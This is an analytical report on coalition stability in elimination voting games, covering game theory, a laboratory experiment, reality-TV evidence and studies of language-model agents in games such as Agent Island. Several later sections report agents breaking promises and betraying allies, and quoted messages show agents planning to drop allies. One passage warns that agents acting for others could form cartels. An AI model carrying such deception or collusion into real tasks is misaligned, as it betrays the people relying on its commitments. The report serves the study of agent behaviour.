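When all players have almost the same power and no two groups are exactly tied, a pair does not last, because the slightly stronger player can eliminate the other. A group of three does last, because if two players eliminated the third, the weaker of the two would be eliminated next.

A group of four removes its strongest member, because the three weakest can win the vote and their coalition will last. Groups of five or six also shrink to three. In a group of six, some trios hold slightly more than half of the power, and the one with the least total power among them rules.

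With seven players, a group of three is too small to win. Groups of four, five or six could win but would not last, so all seven stay together. With eight players, the other seven can again remove the strongest and stop there.

The pattern continues because a stable group of *m* nearly equal players can take over any larger group of fewer than 2*m* players, and a group of exactly 2*m* if they outweigh the other *m*. The next stable size is therefore 2*m* + 1, which gives 1, 3, 7 and 15. Acemoglu and colleagues give the general formula for stable sizes as 2^*k* − 1, where *k* is a whole number.

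The prediction about who leaves is less robust than the prediction about coalition size. Eight players of nearly equal strength remove the strongest because this gives the other seven the largest shares, but the gain over removing someone else may be so small that a grudge or a clumsy speech could easily outweigh it.

### Exactly equal votes

In Agent Island and the Elimination Game, every player has one vote, so groups of the same size have equal power. The main results of Acemoglu and colleagues assume that no two different groups have the same total power. They consider this assumption mild because ties almost never occur when power can take any value. They mention that among three players with equal power, any of the three pairs could rule. The larger cases below are this report's own derivation from their rule.

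With exactly equal votes, each member of a pair has half of the power. Winning takes more than half, so neither can remove the other, and a pair is now stable. This changes every larger size as well:

- Three players fall to two, because any two can remove the third and are then safe.
- Four players stay together. Removing anyone takes three votes, and a trio would not last.
- Five, six or seven players fall to four, because four votes are a majority in each case and a group of four lasts.
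- Eight players stay together. Removing anyone takes at least five votes, and groups of five, six or seven would not last.

A stable group of *m* equal players can take over a group of up to 2*m* − 1, but in a group of 2*m* it has only half the votes. The next stable size is therefore 2*m*, so the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4 and 8.

| Starting players | Farsighted, nearly equal power | Farsighted, exactly equal votes | Myopic, exactly equal votes |
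|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 stay | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 stay | 3, then 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3, then 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 4, then 3, then 2 |
| 7 | 7 stay | 4 | 4, then 3, then 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 stay | 5, then 3, then 2 |

Agent Island and the Elimination Game both remove exactly one player each round, so the rule cannot apply to them literally. It would cut Agent Island's seven players to four at once and remove none of the Elimination Game's eight.

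The tie-break rule also affects which column applies. Exact equality protects a pair only if a tied vote leaves both players in the game. The Elimination Game breaks ties by counting past votes, which gives a slight advantage to a player with no past votes against them, so it is closer to the case of nearly equal power. Agent Island breaks ties with a random draw, so half of the votes can be enough to remove someone, and the model doesn't include that possibility.

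Equal votes also make the prediction less specific. Seven players can form 35 different groups of four, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one to another. It predicts the size of the ruling coalition but not its members, much as Baron and Ferejohn's theory does for equal bargainers.

### What shortsighted players would do

The predictions for farsighted players depend on those players refusing an immediate gain because they foresee what would follow. A myopic player joins the winning coalition that offers the largest share now.

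If powers are unequal, myopic players under majority rule end up with a single ruler. In any group of three or more, the players other than the weakest hold more than half of the power, and in an unequal pair the stronger player does. A majority can therefore always remove someone, and players without foresight have no reason to stop.

Myopic players with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10 make the same first move as farsighted ones, with the three weakest removing the player with power 10. But players 3 and 4 then remove player 5, because this raises both their shares, and player 4 removes player 3. Player 4 takes everything, although two others started with more power. With powers 2, 4, 7 and 10, players 2 and 10 form the winning coalition with the least total power and remove the other two. Player 10 then removes player 2.

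The first vote may not be enough to distinguish myopic players from farsighted ones. Among seven players with equal votes, both kinds form a majority of four. The farsighted four then stay together, while the myopic four drop another member. A test of foresight therefore has to follow the coalition after the first vote.

A lack of foresight in just one player can also change the result. Consider players with powers 20, 35 and 45. Any two can win, and the model predicts that all three will stay together. But if the weakest player shortsightedly joins the middle one, the pair can remove the strongest, and the middle player can then remove the weakest and take the whole prize.

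### How people played with powers 20, 35 and 45

A laboratory experiment published in 2019 used exactly these powers. In it, 132 undergraduates at the University of Hawaii took part in 11 sessions of up to 15 games each. A computer formed new groups of three for each game and assigned the powers at random. The first two games were unpaid practice. The prize in later games was $5, except that the last game was worth $50 in five sessions and $20 in three.

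A randomly chosen player proposed a winning coalition, and its other proposed members voted yes or no. If the yes votes carried more than half of the current power, anyone outside the coalition was out of the game, and the survivors played again. A player who then held more than half of the power could propose to rule alone. The three-person coalition became final if all three accepted it, or if everyone had made a proposal and none had passed. The screen showed what each player would earn from every available coalition if it became final:

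| Final coalition | Player with 20 | Player with 35 | Player with 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $1.00 | $1.75 | $2.25 |
| 20 and 35 | $1.82 | $3.18 | $0 |
| 20 and 45 | $1.54 | $0 | $3.46 |
| 35 and 45 | $0 | $2.19 | $2.81 |

A player who ended up alone received the full $5.

If everyone had been farsighted, all three players would have shared the prize every time. In the pooled sessions, this never happened in more than half of the groups at any point in the sequence of games. In the first few paid games, at least half of the groups ended with one player taking everything. The share of games ending in a three-person coalition rose with experience, from about 30% in games 3 to 8 to about 40% from game 9 onwards, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.013).

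Higher stakes may have helped too. All three players shared the prize in over 60% of the final games worth $50, compared with 40% of those worth $5 or $20. The difference was not statistically significant in a comparison between sessions (p = 0.26), but a regression on individual games found a significant effect for the $50 prize. The $20 prize made no clear difference.

What people proposed depended heavily on their power, as their opening proposals show:

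| Proposer's power | All three | A pair with 20 | A pair with 35 | A pair with 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | – | 34% | 6% |
| 35 | 20% | 73% | – | 7% |
| 45 | 33% | 40% | 27% | – |

The weakest players mostly proposed a coalition of all three players, as the theory predicts. Such proposals made up 41% of their total in the early games and 76% in the later ones. The stronger players usually tried to form a pair, most often with the weakest player.

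Those offers were dangerous for the weakest player, who had 20, to accept. When that player joined a pair proposed by the player with 35, the proposer went on to take everything 70% of the time. When the player with 45 proposed the pair, the proposer took everything 75% of the time. Players with 20 still accepted 39% of the offers from each. Refusing was the better choice in both cases, as the theory predicts. Based on the reported frequencies, the weakest player earned an average of about $0.55 by accepting an offer from the player with 35 and $0.77 by refusing it. For an offer from the player with 45, the averages were about $0.39 for accepting and $0.70 for refusing.

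The stronger players departed from the theory for a different reason. A player with 35 earned $2.84 on average by proposing a pair with the weakest player, compared with $1.80 by proposing that all three stay. Farsighted opponents would have refused the pair, but enough of the actual opponents accepted it to make the offer worthwhile. A player who makes a seemingly shortsighted proposal may therefore have correctly judged that another player is shortsighted.

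The researchers also sorted participants by the strategy that best matched their choices. They classed 44% as following the theory, 23% as myopic and 33% as making the most profitable choice given how others actually behaved. From the early games to the later ones, the myopic share fell from 29% to 19%, and the share following the theory rose from 41% to 55%.

These results mean that knowing whether one language model agent looks ahead is not enough to predict a coalition, because an agent that expects others to be shortsighted has a reason to propose a pair that it plans to betray. The experiment also made foresight relatively easy, with only three players, one step to look ahead, and all the payoffs on the screen.

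### Language models sorting themselves into teams

No one appears to have published an experiment that runs the Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model with language models. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) simulates societies of language models in which some members have more control over a shared resource. It tests how they manage the resource, not which ruling coalition survives a series of removals.

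*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies a different kind of stability through an experiment. It treats team formation as a hedonic game, in which players care only about who is in their own group. Six agents sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. Each agent had scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, and could either join one team or work alone.

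In every round, the agents considered whether to stay or move, and one agent could move. The process stopped when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers then asked each agent three times about every alternative team and used the majority answer. They counted a division into teams as stable if no agent preferred to switch, a condition known as Nash stability. They tried each of six methods of choosing teams twice on 200 questions, which gave 2,400 episodes.

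| Method | Stable divisions |
|---|---|
| Random teams | 28.3% |
| Asking agents directly for their preference | 41.8% |
| Joining the team with the highest immediate value per member | 52.1% |
| Asking agents to reason step by step | 58.4% |
| Taking the majority of several such attempts | 62.7% |
| Five-step protocol | 73.2% |

The five-step protocol told agents to list each team's abilities, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each team would perform, consider the effort of coordinating, and then state a preference. This raised stability by 14.8 percentage points compared with a general instruction to reason step by step. Looking for gaps and overlaps contributed the most. Without that step, stability fell to 65.4%.

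Agents also answered repeated questions more consistently with the protocol (0.86) than when asked directly (0.64). Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more for stable teams than choosing well does. Their evidence can't separate the two, because agents' consistency and their accuracy in judging the teams' values had a correlation above 0.99 across the five methods compared. The test also rewards consistency, since an agent that always answered "stay" would count as perfectly stable in any team.

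A more serious problem is that stable preferences here do not mean stable payoffs. Guo and colleagues define the value of a team of *k* agents as the average of its best scores in the three subjects, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × *k*^1.3. Each member's payoff is this value divided by *k*. Applying the formula to the published scores gives these results:

- An agent working alone pays a cost of 0.15 and receives between 0.51 and 0.57.
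- The best scores across all six agents average 0.76, so no team can exceed this before costs.
- A pair pays a cost of about 0.37. Even with the best possible scores, it would have at most 0.39 to divide, or just under 0.20 each.
- Larger teams leave each member with less still.

By this measure, the only stable outcome would have been for all six agents to work alone, but the average team had 2.1 members. The stability rates therefore measure how often agents said they were content with their teams, not whether those teams were worth staying in.

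Nash stability is also a weaker test than an elimination game needs, because it considers only one agent moving at a time. Three players with equal votes could pass the test because each prefers staying in the trio to leaving on their own, even though two of them could do better by removing the third together. In the hedonic game, an agent can also join a team without its members' consent, and a team can't expel anyone. An agent that reasons well about which team to join may still fail to notice that its teammates plan to remove it.

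Stability also fell with the number of agents, from 82.3% with four to 57.2% with ten. More agents mean more possible moves, and one inconsistent answer can make a division count as unstable. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, stability instead changes abruptly with size, and a group of four players with equal votes lasts but a group of five does not.

It is unclear how far the improvement extends to larger groups. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports the same gain of 14.8 percentage points for a protocol of the same name, but as a combined result for groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Guo and colleagues obtained their gain with six agents, so the matching number is not good evidence that their result was replicated.

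### If agents could make promises binding

All the predictions about self-enforcing coalitions assume that promises can't bind. When the agents are software, the system's designer may choose whether promises bind. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical paper on binding agreements, lists several easy ways for agents to commit themselves, including collateral held by a third party, bonds that an agent forfeits if it leaves, and agreements that a shared protocol carries out automatically.

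Such tools would change who wins in the cases above. If the middle player (35) could bind itself not to remove the weakest (20), the two could safely drop the strongest (45). The weakest player's share would rise from 20% to 36%, and the trio would no longer be stable. With powers 2, 4, 7 and 10, a binding promise would let the weakest player join the strongest, since their combined power of 12 is just enough to win. The weakest player would then receive 17% of the prize instead of being removed. In both cases, the lack of enforceable promises protects the players left out of these pairs.

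Binding promises can also hold together a coalition that outsiders would not want. *Does the grand coalition form?* measures efficiency by the total payoff of the players in the model. It warns that agents acting for others could form a coalition that is efficient by this measure but is a cartel to everyone else.

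## When someone must be removed every round

With seven players and equal votes, the model of Acemoglu and colleagues predicts that four will remove the other three and then stop. But in Agent Island, players must vote someone out every round until two finalists remain, so any coalition of three or more that outlasts its rivals has to remove one of its own members. Theory can still predict the order in which players leave and the round in which allies start voting against one another.

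The usual method is backward induction, which solves the last vote first and then each earlier vote, assuming that players foresee what follows. *Sequential Elimination Voting Games* (2022) applies it to a simpler procedure in which voters take turns striking candidates off a list. The paper proves that farsighted voters choose the same winner as voters who move in the opposite order and always strike the candidate they like least. The theorem doesn't apply to Agent Island, where the voters are also the candidates and each removal takes away a vote.

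### Seven players, worked backwards

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee have formed a bloc against Eve, Fay and Gus. Only winning the game counts, and the jury is equally likely to choose either finalist. The solution below is an original derivation, not a published result.

- With three players left, two votes remove anyone. Ann and Ben vote out Cal and reach the final.
- With four left, a majority takes three votes. Ann and Ben still need Cal, and the three of them vote out Dee.
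- With five left, three votes are again enough, so Ann, Ben and Cal no longer need Dee. They can remove Gus, the last outsider, or drop Dee a round early and remove Gus next.
- With six left, a majority takes four votes. The trio needs Dee, and the bloc removes Fay.
- With seven left, the bloc needs all four of its votes to remove Eve.

The bloc of four therefore contains a trio, and the trio contains a pair. Dee becomes dispensable when five players remain, and Cal when three remain.

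### The member who ranks fourth

Dee gains nothing from this plan, since she finishes fourth and only the winner is rewarded. She could instead join the outsiders in voting against a bloc member, such as Cal. Her switch takes one vote from the bloc and adds one to the outsiders, so the bloc's lead falls by two.

| Players left | Vote if Dee is loyal | Vote if Dee switches | Who leaves if she switches | Her chance of winning the game if she switches |
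|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4–3 | 3–4 | Cal | 1/4 |
| 6 | 4–2 | 3–3 | Cal or Fay, by random draw | 1/6 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 3–2 | Gus, as the bloc planned | 0 |

The chances in the last column assume that Dee's new partners stick together and treat her as an equal. With seven left, she joins a new group of four that controls the later votes. Two of the four reach the final and one wins, so her chance is 1/4. With six left, she first needs the draw to remove Cal, which has a 1/2 chance. Dee, Fay and Gus then hold three of the five remaining votes and each has a 1/3 chance of winning, so Dee's overall chance is 1/6. With five left, the trio outvotes her and can remove her next.

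A rival offer can therefore break any bloc of four at the start, because every such bloc has a member who will finish fourth and Eve, Fay and Gus need only one more vote. But their new bloc would also have a member who would finish fourth, and Ann, Ben and Cal could make that player an offer in turn. As when three players divide 100 points, a better offer can undo any deal until the players vote.

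A bloc that can break may still hold, because nobody can enforce the rival offer either. Dee has to weigh Eve's promise against Ann's, and she may not know that she ranks fourth, especially if Ann has promised both her and Cal a place in the final. A bloc of four is safest when its members have different ideas about which of them ranks last.

Cal has a similar problem. When only the winner is rewarded, third place is worth no more than fourth. With five players left, Cal, Dee and Gus could form a majority, and with four left, Cal and Dee could force a 2–2 tie. Cal has more reason to stay loyal in the Elimination Game, which ranks players by finishing position. That game also starts with eight players, so a majority bloc has at least five members. A single defector from a bloc of five could turn the first vote from 5–3 into a 4–4 tie, but couldn't change the outcome of the next vote, which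 would go from 5–2 to 4–3.

### Blocs on television

Published work on television shows supports parts of this derivation. In *Coordination, Focal Points and Voting in Strategic Situations*, Pogrebna and Blavatskyy (2009) analyzed 100 episodes of the British quiz show *The Weakest Link*. Nine contestants answer questions to build up a shared prize, voting one contestant out each round until the last two compete for all the money. They show that when one target has a three-vote lead, nobody can change the result alone. With four contestants left, such a lead is impossible, and one defector can turn a 3–1 vote into a tie.

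A tie of this kind occurred in the first season of *Survivor*. The last four players, Richard, Rudy, Susan and Kelly, had belonged to the Tagi alliance. Richard and Rudy voted against Susan, while Kelly voted against Richard. Dreyer (2011), in *Learning from Popular Culture*, points out that Susan disliked Kelly more than Richard and preferred Richard to win. But Susan would have lost 2–1–1 if she had voted against Kelly, so she voted against Richard and forced a 2–2 tie, though she still finished fourth.

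Richard and Rudy look like the pair inside the bloc. *Dynamic Competition Networks* (Bonato, Eikmeier and colleagues, 2018) mapped who voted against whom in every US season of *Survivor* and *Big Brother* up to that time, and found that members of an alliance rarely voted against each other. Tagi's members voted against each other more than those of most alliances, but Richard and Rudy never did. The three finalists in the China season never voted against each other either.

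These examples are only weak evidence that pairs and trios form early. The researchers identified the smaller groups after they knew who had reached the end. Also, once the outsiders are gone, allies have to vote against one another whatever they had planned.

Bonato and colleagues also scored players by how often they voted for the same targets as others. The winner had one of the five highest scores in 94.3% of *Survivor* seasons, whereas five players picked at random would include the winner at most 31.3% of the time. *Centrality in dynamic competition networks* (2019) reports a figure of 81.7% for 82 international seasons. These results fit the idea that winners come from the majority bloc, but the score is partly a result of survival, since players who last longer cast more votes and so have more chances to share a target.

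By contrast, Farrell (2005), in *Changing the Rules of Survivor*, thought the best player of one season was Rob, who stayed friendly with everyone, avoided leading an alliance and moved between groups as the deciding vote. Dee has the deciding vote when seven players remain and the other six are split into two groups of three. In the derivation, she loses it when five remain, because the trio can then win without her. Rob didn't win either, which Farrell attributes largely to bad luck.

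An insecure bloc of four could recruit a fifth member. With seven players, it would then win 5–2 and could survive one defection. Larger alliances protect their members better against defection but are more likely to leak their plans, a disadvantage Moore and Stearns discuss in *Law and Economics of Survivor* (2000), quoted in *The Law And Economics (And Game Theory) Of Survivor* (2015).

### When fewer than four votes are enough

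Both test games remove the player with the most votes, so a trio can decide the vote among seven players if the other four split their votes. If those four vote at random, the trio removes its target 35 times in 36. The target survives only if all four choose the same other player, or if three of them do and the random tie-break removes that player instead.

In *Vote-Left*, Knight (2026) calculates a similar advantage in a model of *The Traitors* with 22 players, three of them traitors. The traitors win 75% of games if everyone votes at random, and 94.5% if they all vote for the same target while the others still vote at random.

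Votes on *Survivor* seldom scatter this much. Dreyer found that 96.7% of all votes went to one of the two players with the most votes that round. Even in the first season, when contestants had no earlier games to learn from, the figure was 90.1%. Language models can also concentrate their votes. In the two elimination games tested by He and colleagues, after one player publicly called for a target, 65% of the other players' votes went to that target, compared with 24% expected by chance. A trio that relies on the others splitting their votes may therefore survive one round, but probably not several.

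Players can even agree on a target without discussing it. Contestants on *The Weakest Link* can't arrange their votes, but in the first round one target had a three-vote lead in 73 of the 100 episodes. In 66 of these, it was the contestant with the worst record of answers. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy call this a focal point, a choice that stands out so much that everyone expects the others to make it. By the fifth round, only 19 episodes had such a lead, and the weakest contestant was the target in 12 of them. A majority at the start of an elimination game may reflect an obvious target rather than a coalition.

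### Ties and secret ballots

Agent Island's random draw gives Dee an even chance of removing Cal with six players left. In the Elimination Game, votes from earlier rounds can break a repeated tie instead. Suppose Eve, Fay and Gus voted against Cal in the first round and lost 4–3. If Cal and Fay tie in the next round and again in the revote, Cal leaves because of those three earlier votes. Under this rule, players who are certain to lose a vote should still agree on a target.

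Secret ballots make defecting safer. If Cal leaves by four votes to three in the first round, Ann knows that Ben or Dee switched but not which of them. This protection disappears near the end. If Dee leaves by three votes to one, she knows that the other three all voted against her, and if Cal leaves by two to one, he knows that both Ann and Ben voted against him.

Players who can see the votes retaliate. Contestants on *The Weakest Link* reveal their votes after each round, and Pogrebna and Blavatskyy found that they were more likely to vote against someone who had earlier voted against them. This held in every round after the first except the sixth.

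Knight studies whether the threat of retaliation can make players follow an agreed voting plan. Under the plan, everyone votes for the next surviving player in a set order, so each player receives one vote and a random draw decides who leaves. Anyone who votes differently is easy to identify, and the others vote that person out the next day. If the group followed this plan until the last few rounds and then voted at random, the traitors' chance of winning would fall from 94.5% to 78% in the 22-player example.

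The threat works only if the punishment comes before the game ends. Each full round of *The Traitors* removes two players, one by day and one by night. If two traitors among seven players break the agreement and get their target removed, two traitors and three loyal players remain at the next vote, and the loyal players can still punish a traitor. With six players, the same move leaves two traitors and two loyal players, so the traitors have already won.

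Dee would be hard to deter even with time to spare, because the others can punish her only by removing her, which they already plan to do. The threat of removal is more likely to deter Ann and Ben, who expect to reach the final.

### What the jury changes

If everyone follows the bloc's plan, the jury consists of the three outsiders, Eve, Fay and Gus, plus Dee and Cal. The outsiders have a majority, so Dee and Cal can't decide the winner alone. The finalists, Ann and Ben, both voted against Dee and Cal, so a general dislike of betrayal favors neither unless one of them made more promises or broke them more openly.

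A jury that favors the better speaker has a larger effect. Suppose Ann would beat either of the others in the final, and Ben would beat Cal. With three left, Ben and Cal would each rather face the other than Ann, so both gain by removing her, even though Ben is her closest ally. Ben has a reason to stay loyal only if betraying Ann would lose him too many jury votes, and once removed, she would hold one of the five.

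Richard faced this problem in the first season of *Survivor*, when only he, Rudy and Kelly were left. The winner of a final endurance contest would choose whom to take to the jury vote, and Richard had a pact with Rudy, who was more popular with the jurors. According to Moore and Stearns, Richard would probably lose the jury vote if he won the contest and took Rudy. Taking Kelly would break the pact and might turn Rudy's jury vote against him. Richard withdrew from the contest, Kelly won it and removed Rudy, and Richard beat Kelly by four votes to three. Moore and Stearns consider the withdrawal a disguised betrayal, because Richard got rid of Rudy without voting against him.

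They conclude that rational choice theory did well on *Survivor*, but they base this on one season and stress the players who did best. In a comment on Farrell's essay, the economist John Quiggin made the more general prediction that unpopular players should do well, because everyone wants to face one in the final.

With three contestants left on *The Weakest Link*, the two weaker ones have the most to gain by voting out the strongest, but they often don't. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy found that the other two contestants both voted against the strongest in only 23% of episodes, compared with 32% for the middle one and 37% for the weakest. The middle contestant voted against the strongest in just 38% of episodes, despite having only a 23% chance of winning a final against them.

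One explanation is that some contestants don't look ahead to the final. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) reports that in interviews after their removal, contestants voted out at this stage often seemed unaware that finalists would prefer a weaker opponent. It also notes that removing the weaker player is sometimes right, because a contestant has to consider how the other two will vote. Unlike agents in the test games, contestants can't talk before voting, so the two weaker ones have no way to agree on the strongest as their target.

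Players on other shows do target strong rivals. *Survival May Not be for the Fittest (Lessons from some TV games)* (2008) describes games in which contestants may remove only someone with one of the lowest scores in that round. They often choose a strong player after a bad round. Dreyer found that the kind of strength matters on *Survivor*. When past contestants returned for an all-star season, they first removed Tina, a well-liked former winner. They kept Colby, a stronger athlete, until the seventh episode because he helped his team win contests. The test games have no team contests, so agents don't have this reason to keep a strong rival.

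### Predictions for seven agents

These predictions assume that agents foresee later votes and care only about winning. A test should identify the bloc from private messages sent before the first vote, since a group identified from the results would fit the theory automatically.

1. At least four agents will coordinate the first removal, and five if they doubt one another. It would count against this if two or three coordinated votes were usually enough because the others scattered.
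2. The first two agents to leave will come from outside the bloc. With a bloc of four, this would happen by chance in one game in seven, so a rate no higher than that would count against the prediction.
3. An agent who defects alone will do so with seven or six players left, and a trio will drop its fourth ally with five or four left. Frequent lone defections at five would count against this, as would trios that drop the fourth ally at six. Only a drop at five is evidence of planning, when the trio could have removed an outsider instead. With four left, the ally is the only player outside the trio.
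4. With three players left, the two with the weaker records before juries in other games will remove the one with the strongest. Random voting would send the strongest to the final two thirds of the time, so a rate that high or higher would count against the prediction. If finalists instead kept their oldest ally when a weaker opponent was available, loyalty would be the better explanation.

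## What agents do when they vote one another out

Researchers could test these predictions on Agent Island's public logs, which cover 999 games among 49 models. The analysis that Murphy published with the logs in May 2026 is mostly about who won, but even a list of winners is some evidence of whom agents vote out.

### Why the strongest agent survived

Each game has seven different models, so a model no better than its opponents would win one game in seven, or 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%. Two older OpenAI models came next, GPT-5.2 at 31% and GPT-5.3-codex at 28%.

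Win rates depend on the opposition, so Murphy estimated each model's skill with a Plackett–Luce model, a statistical method for ranking contestants from the results of many contests. A model's chance of winning a game is its skill (λ) divided by the total skill of all seven players. Every model starts with an expected skill of 1. Wins raise the estimate, and wins against strong opponents raise it more. GPT-5.5's estimated skill was 5.64 (95% interval 3.73 to 7.97), and GPT-5.2's was 3.10. Against six opponents with a skill of 1, a model with a skill of 5.64 would win 5.64/11.64 of its games, or 48%.

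The calculation counts only wins, so it can't show whether GPT-5.5 won by avoiding votes or by persuading juries. But a player must reach the final to win, so GPT-5.5 must have been a finalist in at least 45% of its games. Random elimination would have put it in the final 29% of the time (two places for seven players), and the gap is much too large to be luck. If it won four of every five finals, it reached the final in 56% of its games.

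The other agents did not usually vote out the strongest player early, though they had a reason to remove it before the final. When the two finalists came from different companies, a finalist from OpenAI received about 61% of the votes of jurors from other companies, so an agent that faced one in the final was likely to lose.

Hidden names partly explain why GPT-5.5 isn't voted out earlier. The labels are random and models keep no memory of earlier games, so an agent can judge GPT-5.5 only by what it says and does in the current one. By contrast, the returning *Survivor* contestants who voted Tina out first knew that she had already won a season. Showing the model names in half of the games would test this explanation. If it is right, agents should vote GPT-5.5 out earlier in those games.

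The way agents choose targets may also protect strong players. In the recorded game, agents repeatedly said they were voting against whoever gave the weakest or vaguest pitch. A group that does vote this way keeps its best speakers until the final, where speaking well matters most.

Strong agents may also direct the vote. In the two elimination games of He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive of the ten models tested. After it first called for a player's removal, the other players cast 74% of their votes against that player, who was eliminated 69% of the time.

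Agents sometimes talk about removing strong rivals. The blog post *A Game of Bots* quotes messages from the Elimination Game in which DeepSeek R1 wants to vote first against the "loudest threat" and Mistral Small proposes two targets because they seem strategic. In a message published by lechmazur, Claude 3.7 Sonnet plans to drop its closest ally, which it considers too strong to face in the final rounds. These quotations show that agents can make this argument, but not how often they act on it. *A Game of Bots* suggests having a language model pick out the scariest messages from a random sample, and lechmazur presents the messages published there as entertaining examples.

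### The recorded game, vote by vote

Murphy's excerpts from the sample game include all the votes from round 3 and both finalists' voting histories. Other players mention some of their votes in speeches, so a reader can reconstruct most of the game.

| Round | Players | Known votes | Player removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | XTFR and ZJLW against WGWF; PXBB against FDDZ; QSZX against HQKM | WGWF |
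| 2 | 6 | XTFR, PXBB and HQKM against QSZX; ZJLW, QSZX and FDDZ against HQKM | HQKM, by random draw |
| 3 | 5 | XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW against QSZX; QSZX against XTFR; FDDZ against ZJLW | QSZX |
| 4 | 4 | XTFR and PXBB against FDDZ | FDDZ |
| 5 | 3 | XTFR and PXBB against ZJLW | ZJLW |
| Final | 2 | Jury's count not in the excerpts | PXBB wins |

Two of the round 2 votes are inferred. HQKM and QSZX tied with three votes against each. XTFR and PXBB voted against QSZX, and HQKM could not vote against itself, so the three votes against HQKM must have come from ZJLW, QSZX and FDDZ. The third vote against QSZX must then have been HQKM's.

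The trio that controlled round 3, ZJLW, XTFR and PXBB, did not vote together in round 2. ZJLW helped QSZX and FDDZ remove HQKM, while XTFR and PXBB voted to remove QSZX.

ZJLW changed sides after QSZX publicly accused XTFR and PXBB of coordinating their wording. All three members of the new majority gave the accusation as a reason for voting against QSZX. PXBB called it "paranoia framing", and ZJLW called it a defensive move away from concrete standards. The accusation was correct, but it gave the majority a reason for their votes that they could defend in public.

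Only FDDZ found the accusation convincing, and it was voted out next. In its final speech, PXBB said it had based its vote on FDDZ's argument in round 4 that pitches with the same structure were a sign of a bloc. The two players who tried hardest to expose the coalition left in consecutive rounds.

That left the trio of XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW. XTFR and PXBB voted out ZJLW, the fourth consecutive round in which the two had chosen the same target. The streak began before ZJLW joined them. This fits the idea of a pair inside a larger bloc, although some of the agreement was forced because so few players were left. PXBB then beat XTFR in the final.

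The four numbered predictions did not do well, mostly because the game could not test them:

1. *At least four agents coordinate the first removal.* This probably failed. The only known agreement to vote together was between XTFR and ZJLW, and it named no target. WGWF received at least two votes and at most four, because PXBB and QSZX voted elsewhere and WGWF could not vote against itself.
2. *The first two agents to leave come from outside the bloc.* WGWF and HQKM were both outside the later trio, but no bloc of four is visible before the first vote. Choosing the trio because it won in round 3 and then checking that it survived rounds 1 and 2 would be circular.
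3. *Lone defectors act with seven or six players left, and a trio drops its fourth ally with five or four left.* The trio had no known fourth ally. PXBB broke a no-vote promise with five left, if QSZX described their agreement correctly, but it did so as part of a majority. ZJLW and XTFR voted differently with six left, but their known promise to vote together covered only round 1.
4. *With three players left, the two with weaker jury records remove the one with the strongest.* Murphy doesn't say which models played, so their jury records are unknown. PXBB told the jury that "jury threat" talk had not influenced its vote, which suggests that someone had raised the issue. Loyalty to the oldest ally can't explain XTFR's choice, because it voted out ZJLW, its partner since the first round.

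A single game would be weak evidence even if it had tested all four. Murphy chose this one as an illustration, and elimination games depend heavily on luck. He and colleagues ran pairs of games in their version of *Survivor* with the same models in the same seats, and the two games had different winners 73% of the time. With six players equally likely to win, the figure would be 83%.

### How often agents keep their word

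No one appears to have published a count of the pacts made and broken in Agent Island. Murphy lists whether models form collaborating groups as a question for later work.

The closest available count comes from He et al., who had a language model label two kinds of statement in 4,769 speeches from 90 games of Survivor and 150 of Dead Last. The first was a declaration of alliance with a named player, which they counted as kept if the speaker did not vote against that player in the next vote. The second was a call for a joint vote against a named target, which they counted as kept if the speaker voted against that target. Two other labeling methods gave almost the same rates of kept statements.

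| Model | Alliance declarations kept | Joint vote calls kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98% of 322 | 92% of 319 |
| GPT-4o | 83% of 23 | 86% of 93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91% of 80 | 88% of 106 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85% of 103 | 87% of 289 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83% of 46 | 62% of 175 |
| Gemma3-4B | 79% of 34 | 59% of 137 |
| Random voting | 73% | 25% |

Across the ten models, speakers kept about 92% of their alliance declarations. GPT-5-mini made two fifths of the declarations, and without it the rate is about 88%. Some models made so few declarations that their rates are not clearly better than random. GPT-4o, for example, spared its declared ally in about 19 of 23 votes, whereas random voting would have spared the ally in about 17.

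The calls for a joint vote are stronger evidence, because agents followed 83% of their own calls. When weak models broke a call, they tended to vote for a player nobody had named. Strong models instead switched to another player's target after their own target had lost support. Such a switch hardly counts as betrayal, since the agent's plan had already failed.

These rates probably overstate how long alliances last. He and colleagues checked only the next vote, so a speaker who kept a declaration in one round and voted against the same ally two rounds later would still count as having kept it. Both games also stop eliminating players when three remain, so the rates leave out the vote at which promises are hardest to keep. In Agent Island, XTFR had to choose between two promises at that point.

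Discussion seems to produce much of the agreement on whom to vote out. In Survivor games with discussion, 78% of ballots named the player who went out. When He and colleagues removed the discussion, the share fell to 62%, not far above the 55% that random voting would give. Unlike contestants on *The Weakest Link*, agents in Survivor have no quiz answers to guide them, so without messages they mostly scatter their votes.

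Agents are much less reliable in some other games. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often three models, labeled GPT, Claude and Llama, broke their commitments over ten rounds of several repeated games. Llama broke 10% of its commitments in a game about a shared resource and 99% in El Farol, where players decide whether to go to a bar that may be overcrowded. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, GPT broke 97% of its commitments in the first round and 5% in the last. Elimination voting instead gives agents more reason to break commitments late in the game, because allies run out of other targets.

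*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine models in six kinds of one-shot game, with groups of three to ten players. Each player first made a non-binding public announcement. Because the payoffs were fully specified, the researchers could list every case in which a player could break its word and work out who would benefit. The models readily broke public promises for their own gain.

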